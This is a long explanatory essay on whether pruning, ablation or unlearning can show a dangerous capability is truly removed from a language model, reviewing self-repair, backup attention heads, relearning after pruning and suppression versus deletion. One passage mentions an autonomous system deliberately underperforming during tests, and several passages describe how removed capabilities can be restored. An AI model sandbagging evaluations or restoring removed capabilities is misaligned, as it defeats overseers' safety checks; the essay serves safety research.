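# Can Removing Weights Ever Prove That a Dangerous Capability Is Gone?

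## What it means for a capability to be gone

Capability removal means altering a trained AI model so that it can no longer do something, usually something dangerous such as helping a novice grow a pathogen. A developer can delete some of the numbers that make up the model, set them to zero, or change them by training the model further. The developer then tests for the dangerous capability, sees that the score has fallen, and reports that the capability is gone.

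A low test score after weights are removed doesn't prove that a capability is gone. Removing the right weights should remove the capability, since everything a model can do depends on its weights, but the test measures only the model's answers. The model may have kept the capability and failed the test for some other reason. Even if it has lost the capability, it may be able to relearn it in an afternoon.

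### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that might come next. These scores depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while the model is in use. Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about eight billion weights in 36 layers.

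Each token enters the model as a long list of numbers. Each layer in turn reads the list and adds to its values, and the running total is called the residual stream. Inside a layer, attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, so a name at the start of a sentence can affect the prediction at its end. The rest of the layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Its neurons respond to particular patterns and add to the stream. Because every component adds to the same total, deleting one doesn't stop the computation. Later layers receive a somewhat different stream and sometimes compensate for part of what was lost, which researchers call self-repair.

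Most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter stage of further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Companies use it to make a model helpful or to make it refuse certain requests. Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, so capabilities are hardest to remove from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

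In an ablation experiment, a researcher switches off a component of a neural network by setting its output to zero, to an average, or to the value it took on another input, and observes what changes. Pruning permanently deletes weights, neurons or attention heads. Unlearning changes a trained model's weights, typically through more training, so that the model loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. The forget set is the data whose effect should disappear, and the retain set is the data on which the model should still perform well.

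*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can find one training example in a model's weights and delete it like a record in a database, because the weights do not hold examples as separate items. A developer can instead remove the data from the training set and train a new model, at great expense. That new model, which never saw the removed data, is the natural one to compare an altered model with.

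### Three claims about one model

Suppose a developer has a model that can decode Morse code and wants to remove that ability. Morse code assigns a pattern of dots and dashes to each of 26 letters and ten digits, so it fits in a table of 36 rows. The developer prunes the neurons that respond most strongly to dots and dashes, then gives the model 200 messages in Morse code, and it decodes none of them.

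The developer has established that the capability is *not shown*, meaning that the model, as delivered, fails a stated set of tests. Even this modest claim requires testing the copy that will be released. Training usually keeps weights as 32-bit numbers, but companies often release them rounded to 16 bits, and the rounding erases a small enough edit. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, encountered this problem at the AI company Reflection, where they tried existing unlearning methods on harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. In early runs meant to remove programming in Perl, correct Perl code became less likely, but the drop was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved 16-bit copies than in the 32-bit versions. Part of that gap may come from the arithmetic used to run the copies, but a developer who had tested only the 32-bit version would still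 have overstated the edit's effect on the 16-bit copy.

A stronger claim is that the table is *not stored*, meaning that the weights no longer contain the information the capability depends on. The 200 failures don't establish that. Perhaps the pruned neurons only connected the table to requests for decoding, and the model would still answer yes when asked whether three dots stand for S and no when asked whether they stand for T. Proud and Fram found something close to this with geography facts. They used a method that scrambles a model's internal representation of a subject, and in the deepest edits the model's accuracy at ranking the right completion fell to between 47% and 60%. But when they asked the model a yes-or-no question about each candidate, the true answer ranked first every time. The facts survived even though these edits had damaged the rest of the model more than the experiment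 allowed.

A capability is suppressed when the knowledge behind it is harder to reach but still there. This seems to be the usual outcome of unlearning. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined models' intermediate layers as well as their answers and found that most approximate unlearning methods only suppress knowledge, even when the output scores indicate success.

Suppose the developer does remove the Morse table from the weights. The capability may still be *easy to restore*, meaning that bringing it back takes no more than a stated budget of data, computing and skill. Morse code is public and its table has only 36 rows, so a user could fine-tune the model on a page of examples or paste the table into the prompt.

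The retraining needed to recover a capability can be measured relative to a never-taught model or in absolute terms. If the pruned model needs as much retraining as a model that was never taught Morse, then by the relative measure the user has to teach it from scratch. In absolute terms, both models need very little training to learn Morse. Recovery can also take little retraining by the relative measure but a lot in absolute terms. If Morse had several million rows, the pruned model might recover with a tenth of the training the never-taught model needs. Something would evidently have survived the pruning, yet that tenth could be more training than most people could manage. The relative amount is mainly evidence about what the weights still hold, while a person worried about misuse cares about the absolute amount.

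A stronger claim about removal does not always guarantee the weaker ones. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, ranks the claims roughly as if it did, with behavioural suppression at the bottom and true forgetting at the top. It treats true forgetting as a defence against every class of adversary, including those with full access to the weights. This overstates the protection, because an adversary with full access can retrain the model and would have the Morse table back within minutes.

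A model can also pass the test without the table stored in its weights. Given a long enough message, a capable model could work out the table by counting how often each pattern occurs, as codebreakers do. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still end up with a model that draws something very like him, because generative models generalise beyond their examples. Conversely, restoring a model hardened against fine-tuning might take a lot of training even if the whole table is still in its weights.

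Proud and Fram define success by performance alone, regardless of what the weights still store. The loss of other abilities must stay below one limit, and performance on the target capability must stay below another, under every question format and every attack within a fixed budget. They reason that no change to the weights can make recovery impossible, because an attacker with enough computing power can always train a model from scratch, so the practical aim is to make recovery harder. None of the methods they tried met the standard.

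### Why a failure proves less than a success

Capability here means what a model can do when someone tries hard to get it to, as opposed to what it does by default, so a chatbot that declines to decode Morse has not lost the capability. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) offers a more exact definition, in which a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", a word the paper defines in machine-learning terms. The paper treats the model as the function that the weights compute. Everything around that function, including hidden instructions, content filters and the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, belongs to the conditions of the test. On this account, a filter that blocks every message containing dots and dashes does not remove the capability to decode Morse.

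Showing that a capability exists is then fairly easy. If the model decodes one long, unfamiliar message in Morse code, it has the capability. The test does need to be hard to pass by luck, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that passing one test does not establish a capacity. A model could guess the answer to a four-option question, but it is very unlikely to guess forty letters in the right order.

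A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie with the tester. The tokenizer may have fused runs of dots, the prompt may have been clumsy, or the model may have needed room to work step by step. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws known as buffer overflows. A project named Naptime then built better tooling around the model without changing its weights, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when given several. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether the tester has got the best out of the model.

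They allow one partial exception. If evaluators were reliably better than any attacker at drawing out capabilities, their failure to find one would be some evidence that people couldn't misuse it. Releasing the weights removes most of the evaluators' advantage, so the exception is weakest for the models where removal matters most. It also doesn't cover a system that acts on its own, which might use abilities no evaluator found or deliberately underperform during tests.

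Testing a model after removal has one advantage over ordinary testing, which is that the same questions worked on the original model. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this earlier success establishes that the target was present. If a tester got 190 of 200 messages decoded before the pruning and none after, the failure can't be blamed on a prompt too poor to work. But the pruning may have broken only the route the model used for those questions and left others open.

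Comparing a pruned model with one that was never taught the capability has a related limit. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) develops an earlier argument by Mahran that a judge who compares two things through its own perceptions can certify that they differ but not that they are the same. An evaluator who finds no difference between the two models has learned only that these tests do not distinguish them.

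### What a score at chance level can mean

Many tests of dangerous knowledge are multiple choice. With four options, random guessing gives 25%, and developers often treat a drop to about that score as success. The Morse model could score 25% for several reasons. The table may be gone. It may be intact, with the model trained to give uninformative answers whenever dots and dashes appear. Or the pruning may have damaged the model so broadly that it can no longer follow a question with four options, on Morse or anything else. A score far below 25% would suggest that the model still has the knowledge, because it has to know the right answer to avoid it consistently.

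Proud and Fram's attempts to remove Perl show that models can fail the same test in very different ways. They graded programs by running them, so code that did not work scored nothing whatever the reason. When they edited a single layer, the failed programs were still recognisable as Perl. When they edited three spread-out layers, or all 36, the model soon produced truncated or empty output. The decline could also be abrupt, which leaves little room to stop at the right moment. In one run on all layers, the share of problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps. Three of five further runs damaged the model's ability in Bash, another programming language, before its Perl ability had fallen far enough. The models had at most eight billion weights, which is small by current standards, and the result may not carry over to large ones. It does show why a score on the forget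 set means little without tests of neighbouring skills.

A chance-level score may not be the right target. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, observe that a model retrained without the forget set can still give partly correct answers by inferring them from other things it learned. A model that refuses every question would score lower and resemble the retrained model less. They want to reserve the word "unlearning" for cases where someone names the exact data to delete and compares the result with a model retrained without them. Others have formalized this definition mathematically. Most safety work would then need another name, but their criticism of scoring would still apply, because a benchmark that counts only missing answers rewards methods that hide answers.

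### What researchers want from removal, and who relies on it

The safety literature often states its goals without distinguishing what a model shows from what it stores. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, defines forgetting to mean that the updated system should no longer "exhibit or retain" what the forget data demonstrate. A method could meet one of these requirements and fail the other. The review recognizes this, stating that methods relying on fine-tuning or basic parameter adjustments typically mask capabilities, and listing resistance to relearning among the things an evaluation should measure.

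Barez and colleagues mainly argue that deleting data is different from controlling a capability. Specific facts may be fairly localised in a model, but a capability arises from many pieces of knowledge working together, perhaps from different subjects, and most of those pieces are harmless. A model that has lost its knowledge of security exploits might rebuild them from basic programming concepts, which any useful model needs. Deletion can also make a model less safe, since a model that knows nothing about software vulnerabilities may fail to notice them in the code it writes. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning is promising for removing identifiable data, as privacy law may require, but can be only one part of a wider approach to dangerous capabilities. They consider verifying that unlearning has worked an open problem.

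In *Position*, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) argue that capability control should be a goal separate from alignment, and they define it by its outcome. Alignment in their sense makes a model follow human intentions and values, which depend on context. Capability control sets hard limits by inhibiting or erasing a capability so that neither ordinary users nor adversaries can elicit it. Inhibition would therefore be enough if it held under attack, but they doubt that it usually does, and they call for evaluations that could certify absence. They answer the objection that knowledge in large models is too entangled to remove cleanly by arguing that making it harder to extract is worthwhile in itself, because most realistic attackers have limited resources. That seems right, but the claim of safety then depends on the resources an attacker is assumed to have, and a developer who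 doesn't state them hasn't said how much safety the removal provides.

Developers about to release open weights have the most at stake, since they cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Some would like to base a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, on an inability claim, which says that the model cannot do the harmful thing even if someone tries to make it. Proud and Fram conclude that unlearning after training cannot support such a case on its own today. Evaluators need to know which claim they are testing, because each requires different work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to examine the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, which no test of the model as delivered can reveal.

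Regulators mostly see the results secondhand. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* that the EU's AI Act builds benchmarks into several of its provisions, and warn that governments may otherwise rely on incomplete or selectively reported information. The wording of the reports they receive can further blur the distinction between a capability that is absent and one that is suppressed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in its passage on unlearning, describes fine-tuning models to "lack" capabilities in high-risk domains, then gives the example of algorithms that "suppress" them.

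## Backup attention heads in GPT-2 Small

The most direct way to remove a capability is to find the components that produce it and delete them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did something close to this in *Interpretability in the Wild*, although they wanted to explain a model rather than make it safer. They worked out how GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, predicts which of two people a sentence will name next. When they switched off the three attention heads that appeared to supply the name, the model still predicted it almost as well as before.

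### The name task

A typical test sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues measured success by subtracting the model's score for "John", called a logit, from its logit for "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

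A model can solve the task by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads that together carry out roughly this procedure. Some detect that "John" has occurred before. Others, in layers 7 and 8, make later heads attend less to "John", meaning that those heads draw less information from that word. Three *name mover heads*, numbered 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head within it), perform the last step. At the end of the sentence, they attend mainly to "Mary", and they raise the score of whatever name they attend to. In a simulation that fed each of them a name directly, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

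Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to a name and lower its score instead of raising it. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers and guessed that they keep the model from being too confident, since training penalises confident mistakes heavily.

### Ablating the name movers

Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers depend on its usual output being present. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced each output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. The average still encodes that a name appears at this point in the sentence, but not which name.

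The researchers ablated all three name movers at once to check that they hadn't overlooked any similar heads. The logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, and most of it now came from heads that had contributed little before the ablation. The researchers named eight of these *backup name mover heads*. Four closely resembled the original name movers, while the rest behaved in more varied ways. Some of the recovery came from other heads copying the right name, and some came from the negative name movers, which lowered that name's score less than before. One of them, head 10.7, even began to raise it.

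Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause but did not settle the question. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

The experiment also showed that the researchers' list of 26 attention heads left out parts of the model that matter once other parts are gone. With all the other heads ablated, the 26 still achieved 87% of the full model's score, but an incomplete list can pass that test. If a model had two identical circuits and needed only one, either would reproduce its behaviour, and deleting that one would change nothing. So the researchers removed the same heads from the list and from the full model and compared the scores of what was left. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to try. Removing random subsets and whole groups of heads revealed little, but a search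 that chose heads one at a time to widen the gap found cases where the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, most of the full model's original 3.56.

### Self-repair beyond the name task

Backup heads might have been peculiar to GPT-2 Small. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a model about fifty times larger, a member of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family with seven billion weights. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole attention layers instead of single heads.

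McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance. The *direct effect* is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The *total effect* is how far that score falls when the layer is ablated and every later layer can react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation also deprives later layers of information they use. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

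McGrath and colleagues also found late MLP layers that normally lower the score of the leading answer, but lowered it less after an ablation. In the middle of the network, where the reactions were strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost score. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for them to occur. They conjectured instead that ordinary training may occasionally break components, which would favour networks that can do without them.

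In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained part of the effect by studying head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", the early layers tend to predict a second "love". Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the score for repeating it, which makes "war" more likely. This behaviour, copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. It also leads to self-repair without a dedicated mechanism. In the name task, the name movers raise the score for "Mary" and head 10.7 lowers it. When the name movers are ablated, head 10.7 lowers the score much less, which offsets part of the loss.

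By McDougall and colleagues' measure, heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the name task. The backup heads worked differently, attending less to a name while the name movers were copying it and more once the copying stopped. The researchers could not fully identify the signal these heads respond to.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the search from narrow tasks to general text, including a million tokens from the training data of the model Pythia-1B. They ablated single heads and defined self-repair as the part of a head's direct effect on the final logit that remains after ablation. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

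Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was partial and erratic. The repair for a given head could be nearly absent on one token and excessive on another, so the model sometimes did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair and described two that contribute to it.

One of them comes from LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before the transformer turns it into scores (logits). Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains. If the correct token's logit was 15 and the divisor shrinks by 2%, the logit gains about 0.3, although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda give around 30% as a rough indication of how much this rescaling contributes.

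In the other mechanism, a small number of neurons suppress a token that earlier components have promoted, and suppress it less when the promotion stops. When one head was ablated in Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most restored a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt.

Neither mechanism requires a spare component that is inactive until another fails. But Rushing and Nanda also discussed a hypothesis closer to the original idea of a backup. Several heads may be able to do the same job, with the earliest one doing it and leaving a signal that it is done, and a later one doing it if that signal is absent. In support, they noted that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and start to do so in the name task when they receive the input that the name movers normally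 get. As evidence against the hypothesis, heads that continue a repeated sequence don't seem to have such backups.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu challenged this patchwork of explanations in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), arguing that self-repair comes from a single response that is already present before any ablation. In their view, earlier studies could not detect this because a deletion compares only two conditions. Observing a component with and without its neighbour can't show whether the component switched on at some threshold or had been responding in proportion all along.

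They therefore changed the neighbour's signal in steps. Four open models, each with seven to nine billion weights, judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in a single fact, and the team kept the pairs a model judged correctly. In each model, they found a *core* of one or two neurons that accounted for much of the verdict.

Suppose a core neuron has an output of 5 on the true statement of a pair and 1 on the false one. The midpoint, 3, favours neither verdict. On the true statement, an output of 5 is a dose of +1, which is the intact model. An output of 3 is a dose of 0, with no signal either way, and an output of 1 is a dose of −1, the signal for the opposite verdict. In general, setting the neuron to a value *v* delivers the dose

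λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ,

where *m* is the midpoint and Δ is the neuron's output on the other statement minus its output on this one.

Zero ablation, one of the usual methods, sets the example neuron to 0. By the formula, this is a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which pushes the signal past the level for a false statement instead of removing it. On the false statement the dose is +1.5, which strengthens the signal the neuron was already carrying.

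| Method | What replaces the output | Main weakness | Dose for the example neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | Later layers may rely on the usual output, and the residual stream can change size sharply | −1.5 on the true statement, +1.5 on the false one |
| Mean ablation | The average over a reference set | The result depends on the set, and the dose can be extreme for individual pairs | 0, if the average is 3 |
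| Resample ablation | The output on another input, chosen at random | Each draw gives a different result, so the method needs many draws | Near +1 or −1, depending on whether the other statement belongs to the same class |

Mean ablation looks neutral in the table only because the average happens to match this pair's midpoint. For a pair with outputs of 2.2 and 1.8, replacing the higher output with 3 gives a dose of +5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in their data. The ablation method also affects how LayerNorm rescales activations. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in a small Pythia model, on the tokens where it mattered most. LayerNorm's divisor shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 98.75% under mean ablation and on 90.66% under resample ablation.

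### A standing opposition

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later component supported the correct verdict. They gave the component the output it would have had on the other statement of the pair and recorded how far the correct verdict's lead fell. Between doses of −1 and +1, the range that real inputs produce, the support followed a nearly straight line:

*E*(λ) = *own* + γλ.

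Here *own* is what the component contributes regardless of the core, and γ is the strength of its link to the core. A component with a positive γ is a *relay*, which passes on the core's signal, and one with a negative γ is a *counterweight*, which opposes that signal even in the intact model.

A counterweight can look like self-repair. Suppose a head adds 3 units to the right answer's lead, a counterweight with *own* = 0 and γ = −1 subtracts 1, and the rest of the model adds 4, giving a lead of 6. An ablation that delivers a dose of 0 removes the head's 3 units and also the counterweight's −1, because a counterweight with *own* = 0 has no output at that dose. The lead drops to 4, so the head appears to contribute 2 units instead of 3, even though no component has switched on.

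An idle backup would produce the same fall. If the head adds 3, the rest of the model adds 4, and a backup starts adding 1 when the head is removed, the lead falls from 7 to 5. Intermediate doses can distinguish a backup from a counterweight. At a dose of +0.5, the counterweight contributes −0.5, whereas a backup that responds only below some threshold could still contribute 0.

Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable link to it, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays. One neuron in Gemma went from −2.1 in the intact model to about +1.1 at a dose of −1. A neuron that always opposes the core supports the right answer once the core carries the wrong signal. Reversing the core's signal this way removed 52.7% to 56.6% of the model's total effect on the verdict, depending on the model.

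Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines on doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them on +0.5 and −0.5. The predictions reached an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. The weights also helped predict links, because a component's link tended to be stronger the more closely its input weights matched the core's output. The match did not indicate whether the component was a counterweight or a relay.

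They then returned to GPT-2 Small and varied the signal of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had the strongest link, about seven times as strong as the next head's. Ahmad and colleagues list five of the other six as backup name movers. On their reading, the backup heads had been opposing the name movers all along, and the apparent rescue was this opposition weakening.

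The evidence for a graded response is good, but it doesn't prove that no component switches on. The main experiment covers only one task, the true-or-false verdict. The team also studied only components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so 68 of 81 is not an estimate for the whole model. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, and a gentle curve through the same points predicted the responses at those doses better than the straight line did. Each point was an average over hundreds of statement pairs, which could look smooth even if a component switched on at a different dose for each pair.

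Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a component that is idle in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation. Two candidates are heads 10.1 and 10.6, which Wang and colleagues had counted among the four backups most like name movers. Neither responded measurably as the dose changed, although all ten heads did by a second measure. The experiment left name mover 10.0 active, so it can't show what these two heads do when all three name movers are removed.

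Ahmad and colleagues calculated that renormalisation, the division performed by LayerNorm and similar steps, explained at most 4.5% of the change in three example neurons. This doesn't refute the earlier figure of around 30%. Deletion tends to shrink the residual stream, while replacing a signal with its opposite need not, and the team states that its calculation does not apply to deletion.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) also supports the idea of dormant backups. It proves that measuring individual components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method removes the main heads first, then ranks the remaining components by how much more damage ablating each one does than it did in the intact model. The method recovered the known backup heads in GPT-2 Small and also worked on eight models outside the GPT-2 family.

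### Two opposite errors about removal

Suppose that naming the indirect object were dangerous, and that a developer had deleted the three name movers. The developer could truthfully report having removed the heads with the largest direct effect on the answer, but the capability would have survived with 95% of its original margin. Similarly, in the verdict experiments, the average verdict was still correct when the core carried the signal for the opposite answer, in the three models for which Ahmad and colleagues give the figures. A low ablation score is also unreliable evidence that a component contributes little, because a model can perform almost as well without a component that contributes a great deal. McGrath and colleagues concluded that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation.

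A developer who sees the capability survive may delete more until the score collapses, but the collapse can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small could still do the name task after they ablated any single MLP layer except the first, but not after they ablated all the MLP layers after the first. The model also uses those eleven layers for everything else it does, so the failure is not evidence that anyone had located the name task or removed it cleanly. Rushing and Nanda warn that ablations can put a network into internal states that no input would produce, where its behaviour is hard to predict. As in Proud and Fram's Perl experiments, testing only the target skill would miss such damage.

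Both errors appear in an experiment on an unusual kind of transformer. In *Directional Routing in Transformers*, Taylor (2026) trained a model of 433 million weights with an added router, a small network that decides for each input which parts of a head's output to filter out. The model could continue a repeated sequence with 93.4% accuracy. Ablating the three heads identified with this skill reduced accuracy to 92.5%, while ablating a set of control heads reduced it to 86.6%. Turning off the router reduced it to zero but also damaged the model broadly. Turning it off in just one layer raised perplexity, a measure of the model's prediction error on text, from 15.0 to 57.6. The result comes from one training run of one design, so it can't be generalised to standard models, but it does show why a removal experiment needs controls.

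A conclusion about removal doesn't require settling the dispute over self-repair. An ablation measures a component's importance by how far the score falls, but whether the capability is gone depends on what remains. In the counterweight example, the score fell by 2 and 4 remained, and the size of the drop doesn't determine how much remains. If dormant backups exist, part of the remainder comes from components that may look irrelevant until the deletion. It comes from routes that were already active if there are only standing counterweights. In either case, a developer can be right that a component matters and still be wrong to infer that deleting it deletes the capability.

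Rushing and Nanda point out that self-repair is less of a problem for research that only has to separate important components from unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they tend to stand out even when ablation understates their effect. This is little help to a developer who has to show that no working route to the capability is left.

The two accounts would still lead a developer to search differently. If the links are standing ones, then before deleting anything, the developer can get some idea from the weights of which components will respond. If some backups are dormant, the developer has to delete the main components, look for new ones, and repeat. With either method, the developer can't tell whether they have found the last route.

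These experiments mostly measure how well a model predicts a single next word, which is a favorable test for self-repair. A dangerous capability usually takes many steps, and small losses at each step could add up to a real loss of ability. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the release of counterweights might also help explain why models recover abilities after unlearning, but they present this as a conjecture, without evidence. Their experiments, like the others here, left the remaining weights unchanged. Further training changes those weights and can restore a function even if it had no backup at the time of the deletion.

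## Pruned neurons and concepts that come back

Nobody who receives only a pruned model can switch the deleted weights back on, but retraining may still restore the capability.

### Scoring neurons for deletion

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced selective pruning, which deletes the neurons that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set. They usually measured a neuron's importance to a dataset, *I*, as the average absolute size of its output on that dataset. The score is then

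Score(*n*) = *I*(forget, *n*) / (*I*(retain, *n*) + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on computer code and 0.1 on ordinary text scores about 6. One that averages 0.6 on both scores about 1 and will probably survive, although it is just as active on code. To delete a neuron, the method sets the weights leading into and out of it to zero. Pochinkov and Schoots removed 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recalculated the scores after each round, partly because backup components can take over after a deletion.

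In their main experiment, they removed programming ability from several models while trying to preserve general text prediction. In OPT-6.7B, a model from Meta, accuracy on general text fell by 5% when next-token accuracy on code was cut by about 35%, and by 20% when it was cut by about 80%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

Pruning removed narrower targets more cleanly. An image classifier's accuracy at recognising rockets fell from 93.9% to zero, while its accuracy on the other classes fell only from 89.8% to 89.4%. In Llama 2 7B, the share of toxic comments fell from 1.5% to zero with almost no loss of general knowledge.

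Pochinkov and Schoots thought that pruning was more likely than other methods to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. They did not test this by retraining the pruned models, because of the expense. They also left open whether a pruned model had lost its knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle text laid out like code.

### Location names in DistilBERT

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) pruned small language models and then retrained them. The clearest results come from DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights. They first fine-tuned it to label the names of people, places and organisations, making three passes through about 15,000 sentences. They then ranked its neurons by how differently each responded to location names and to other words, deleted the top half, and retrained the model on the same sentences.

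Deleting the neurons lowered the model's F1 score from 0.937 to 0.034. F1 penalises both missed and false labels and has a maximum of 1. Two epochs of retraining raised the score to 0.915, and eight raised it to 0.928. On location names alone, in a single run, the score fell from 0.959 to 0.049 and rose to 0.941 after two epochs.

The recovery took little compute in absolute terms, since the whole procedure, including the first fine-tuning, ran in about an hour on one graphics card. This is weak evidence that the pruned model still stored anything about the task, because the model may largely have learned it again. The original fine-tuning had taken only three epochs on the same data, and the experiment had no comparison model that had never been taught the task.

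The concept reappeared in a different place. Before pruning, DistilBERT's last layer held 22% of the neurons that responded most distinctively to location names. After retraining, it held 9%, while the share in the fourth of its six layers rose from 14% to 20%. DistilGPT2 showed a similar shift to earlier layers, and in GPT-2 the concept spread out fairly evenly. Because the measure ranks neurons against others in the same model, it shows where a concept is but not how much of it has returned.

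A control experiment weakens the DistilGPT2 result. Deleting the model's supposed location neurons reduced the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting a random half reduced it from 0.443 to 0.219. The ranking evidently did not identify the neurons the model's performance depended on.

### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. This makes relocation easier because a pruned concept can return in a neuron that already responds to other concepts. Before pruning, one surviving neuron in DistilBERT's fifth layer responded most strongly to words including "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight, "Maltese" and "Malaysian" ranked highest, but "Bronze" and "Egyptian" were among the top words again.

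A neuron that responds to "Egyptian" already receives some information about countries, so a small change to its weights can make it respond to place names too. Lo and colleagues found that the neurons that came to represent the deleted concept had tended to respond to similar concepts beforehand, but the data were scattered and they cautioned against drawing a definite link. Polysemantic neurons also help explain why pruning causes collateral damage, because deleting one affects every concept it helps to represent.

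A lost function can also return to its old position if the components there remain trainable. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) damaged the function by fine-tuning on corrupted data rather than by zeroing weights. After retraining on clean data, the attention heads that had dropped out of the computation re-formed in their original places. An auditor looking for a returning capability would therefore have to examine both the old location and the rest of the network.

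### Deletions that restore an ability

Pruning can also bring back an ability that earlier training seemed to have removed. Jain, Kirk and colleagues showed this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), using small transformers trained on artificial strings of letters. They first trained a model to count letters, mostly the letter *a*, then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b* on strings that nearly always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*.

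The model could solve the new task by counting each *a* as before and adding one. Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*. Anyone looking only at the fine-tuned model's answers would conclude that it could no longer count *a*. When the researchers deleted the 5 to 15 neurons that most interfered with the original task, the model counted *a* again and became worse at counting *b*. This worked when the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, so each training step changed the weights only slightly. Researchers have since used pruning to reverse RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles internal representations.

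Jain and colleagues also trained models to write children's stories, then fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. One of these models put twists in 12% of its stories, the same share as a model that had never been taught to write them. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, the fine-tuned model used them in 56% of its stories and the never-taught model in 31%. After 3,000 steps, the never-taught model had caught up. Nearly all the reported percentages are rounded sixteenths, which suggests samples of only about 16 stories. But the prediction error on stories with twists supports the same conclusion, because it soon fell lower in the fine-tuned models than it ever did in the never-taught ones.

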